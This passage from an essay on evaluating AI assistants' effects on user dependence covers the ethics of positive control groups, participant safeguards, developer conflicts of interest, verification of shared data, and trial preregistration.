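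*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking the statistical power that large trials provide, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is particularly useful for finding harms that nobody expected. But a developer's claim that its assistant doesn't increase dependence is a yes-or-no answer, and a few detailed interviews can't support it.

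### Objections from ethics and independence

People in a positive control group get an assistant that the researchers expect to be worse for them. Google DeepMind's researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used small sums of money and invented products. It is harder to find a harmless substitute for dependence. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that about one additional person in every 23 given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one would come to want it more while liking it less, or about 17 people in a positive control group of 400.

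An ethics board could reasonably accept this, because the pattern is an early warning sign rather than an illness and millions of people already use companion apps without supervision, but it should insist on safeguards. Kirk and colleagues had two review bodies screen their plans, gave participants a button to report harm during every conversation, and explained the research at the end. A developer should also agree in advance when to stop the trial, and let someone outside the company make that decision.

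Vulnerable people should not be in the positive control group, but excluding them from all research doesn't protect those who already use the product. Clinicians could follow a small group of these users who agree to take part, without asking anyone to use the assistant more, and move to a randomised trial only if the first results gave no cause for alarm. This would take longer and would still miss people who refuse to see a clinician.

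The last objection is that developers test their own products. Fang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT had 11 authors, four of whom worked for OpenAI. That doesn't make the results wrong, and some designs need the company's help, because only the company can alter a closed model or assign its users to different versions. But the company has an interest in how the researchers choose the margin, the comparison and the outcome. An outside team should make those choices, and its contract should guarantee, before anybody knows the results, the right to publish them. According to Paskov and colleagues, whether researchers can get such terms depends partly on how much they need the company.

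Sharing the data helps, but somebody has to check it. The trial guidelines rank studies by how far outsiders have verified them, from studies that only disclose what the researchers did to studies that others have repeated. They cite research in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study but only 34 per cent closely matched its numbers. Such differences could change the result when an assistant passes by a few hundredths of a point.

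Registration matters even more, because a company could otherwise run several studies and publish only the best. Suppose the new assistant is exactly as harmful as the margin allows. It has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a single study by luck, but about a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. Registering every study before it starts would let outsiders know about the unpublished ones.
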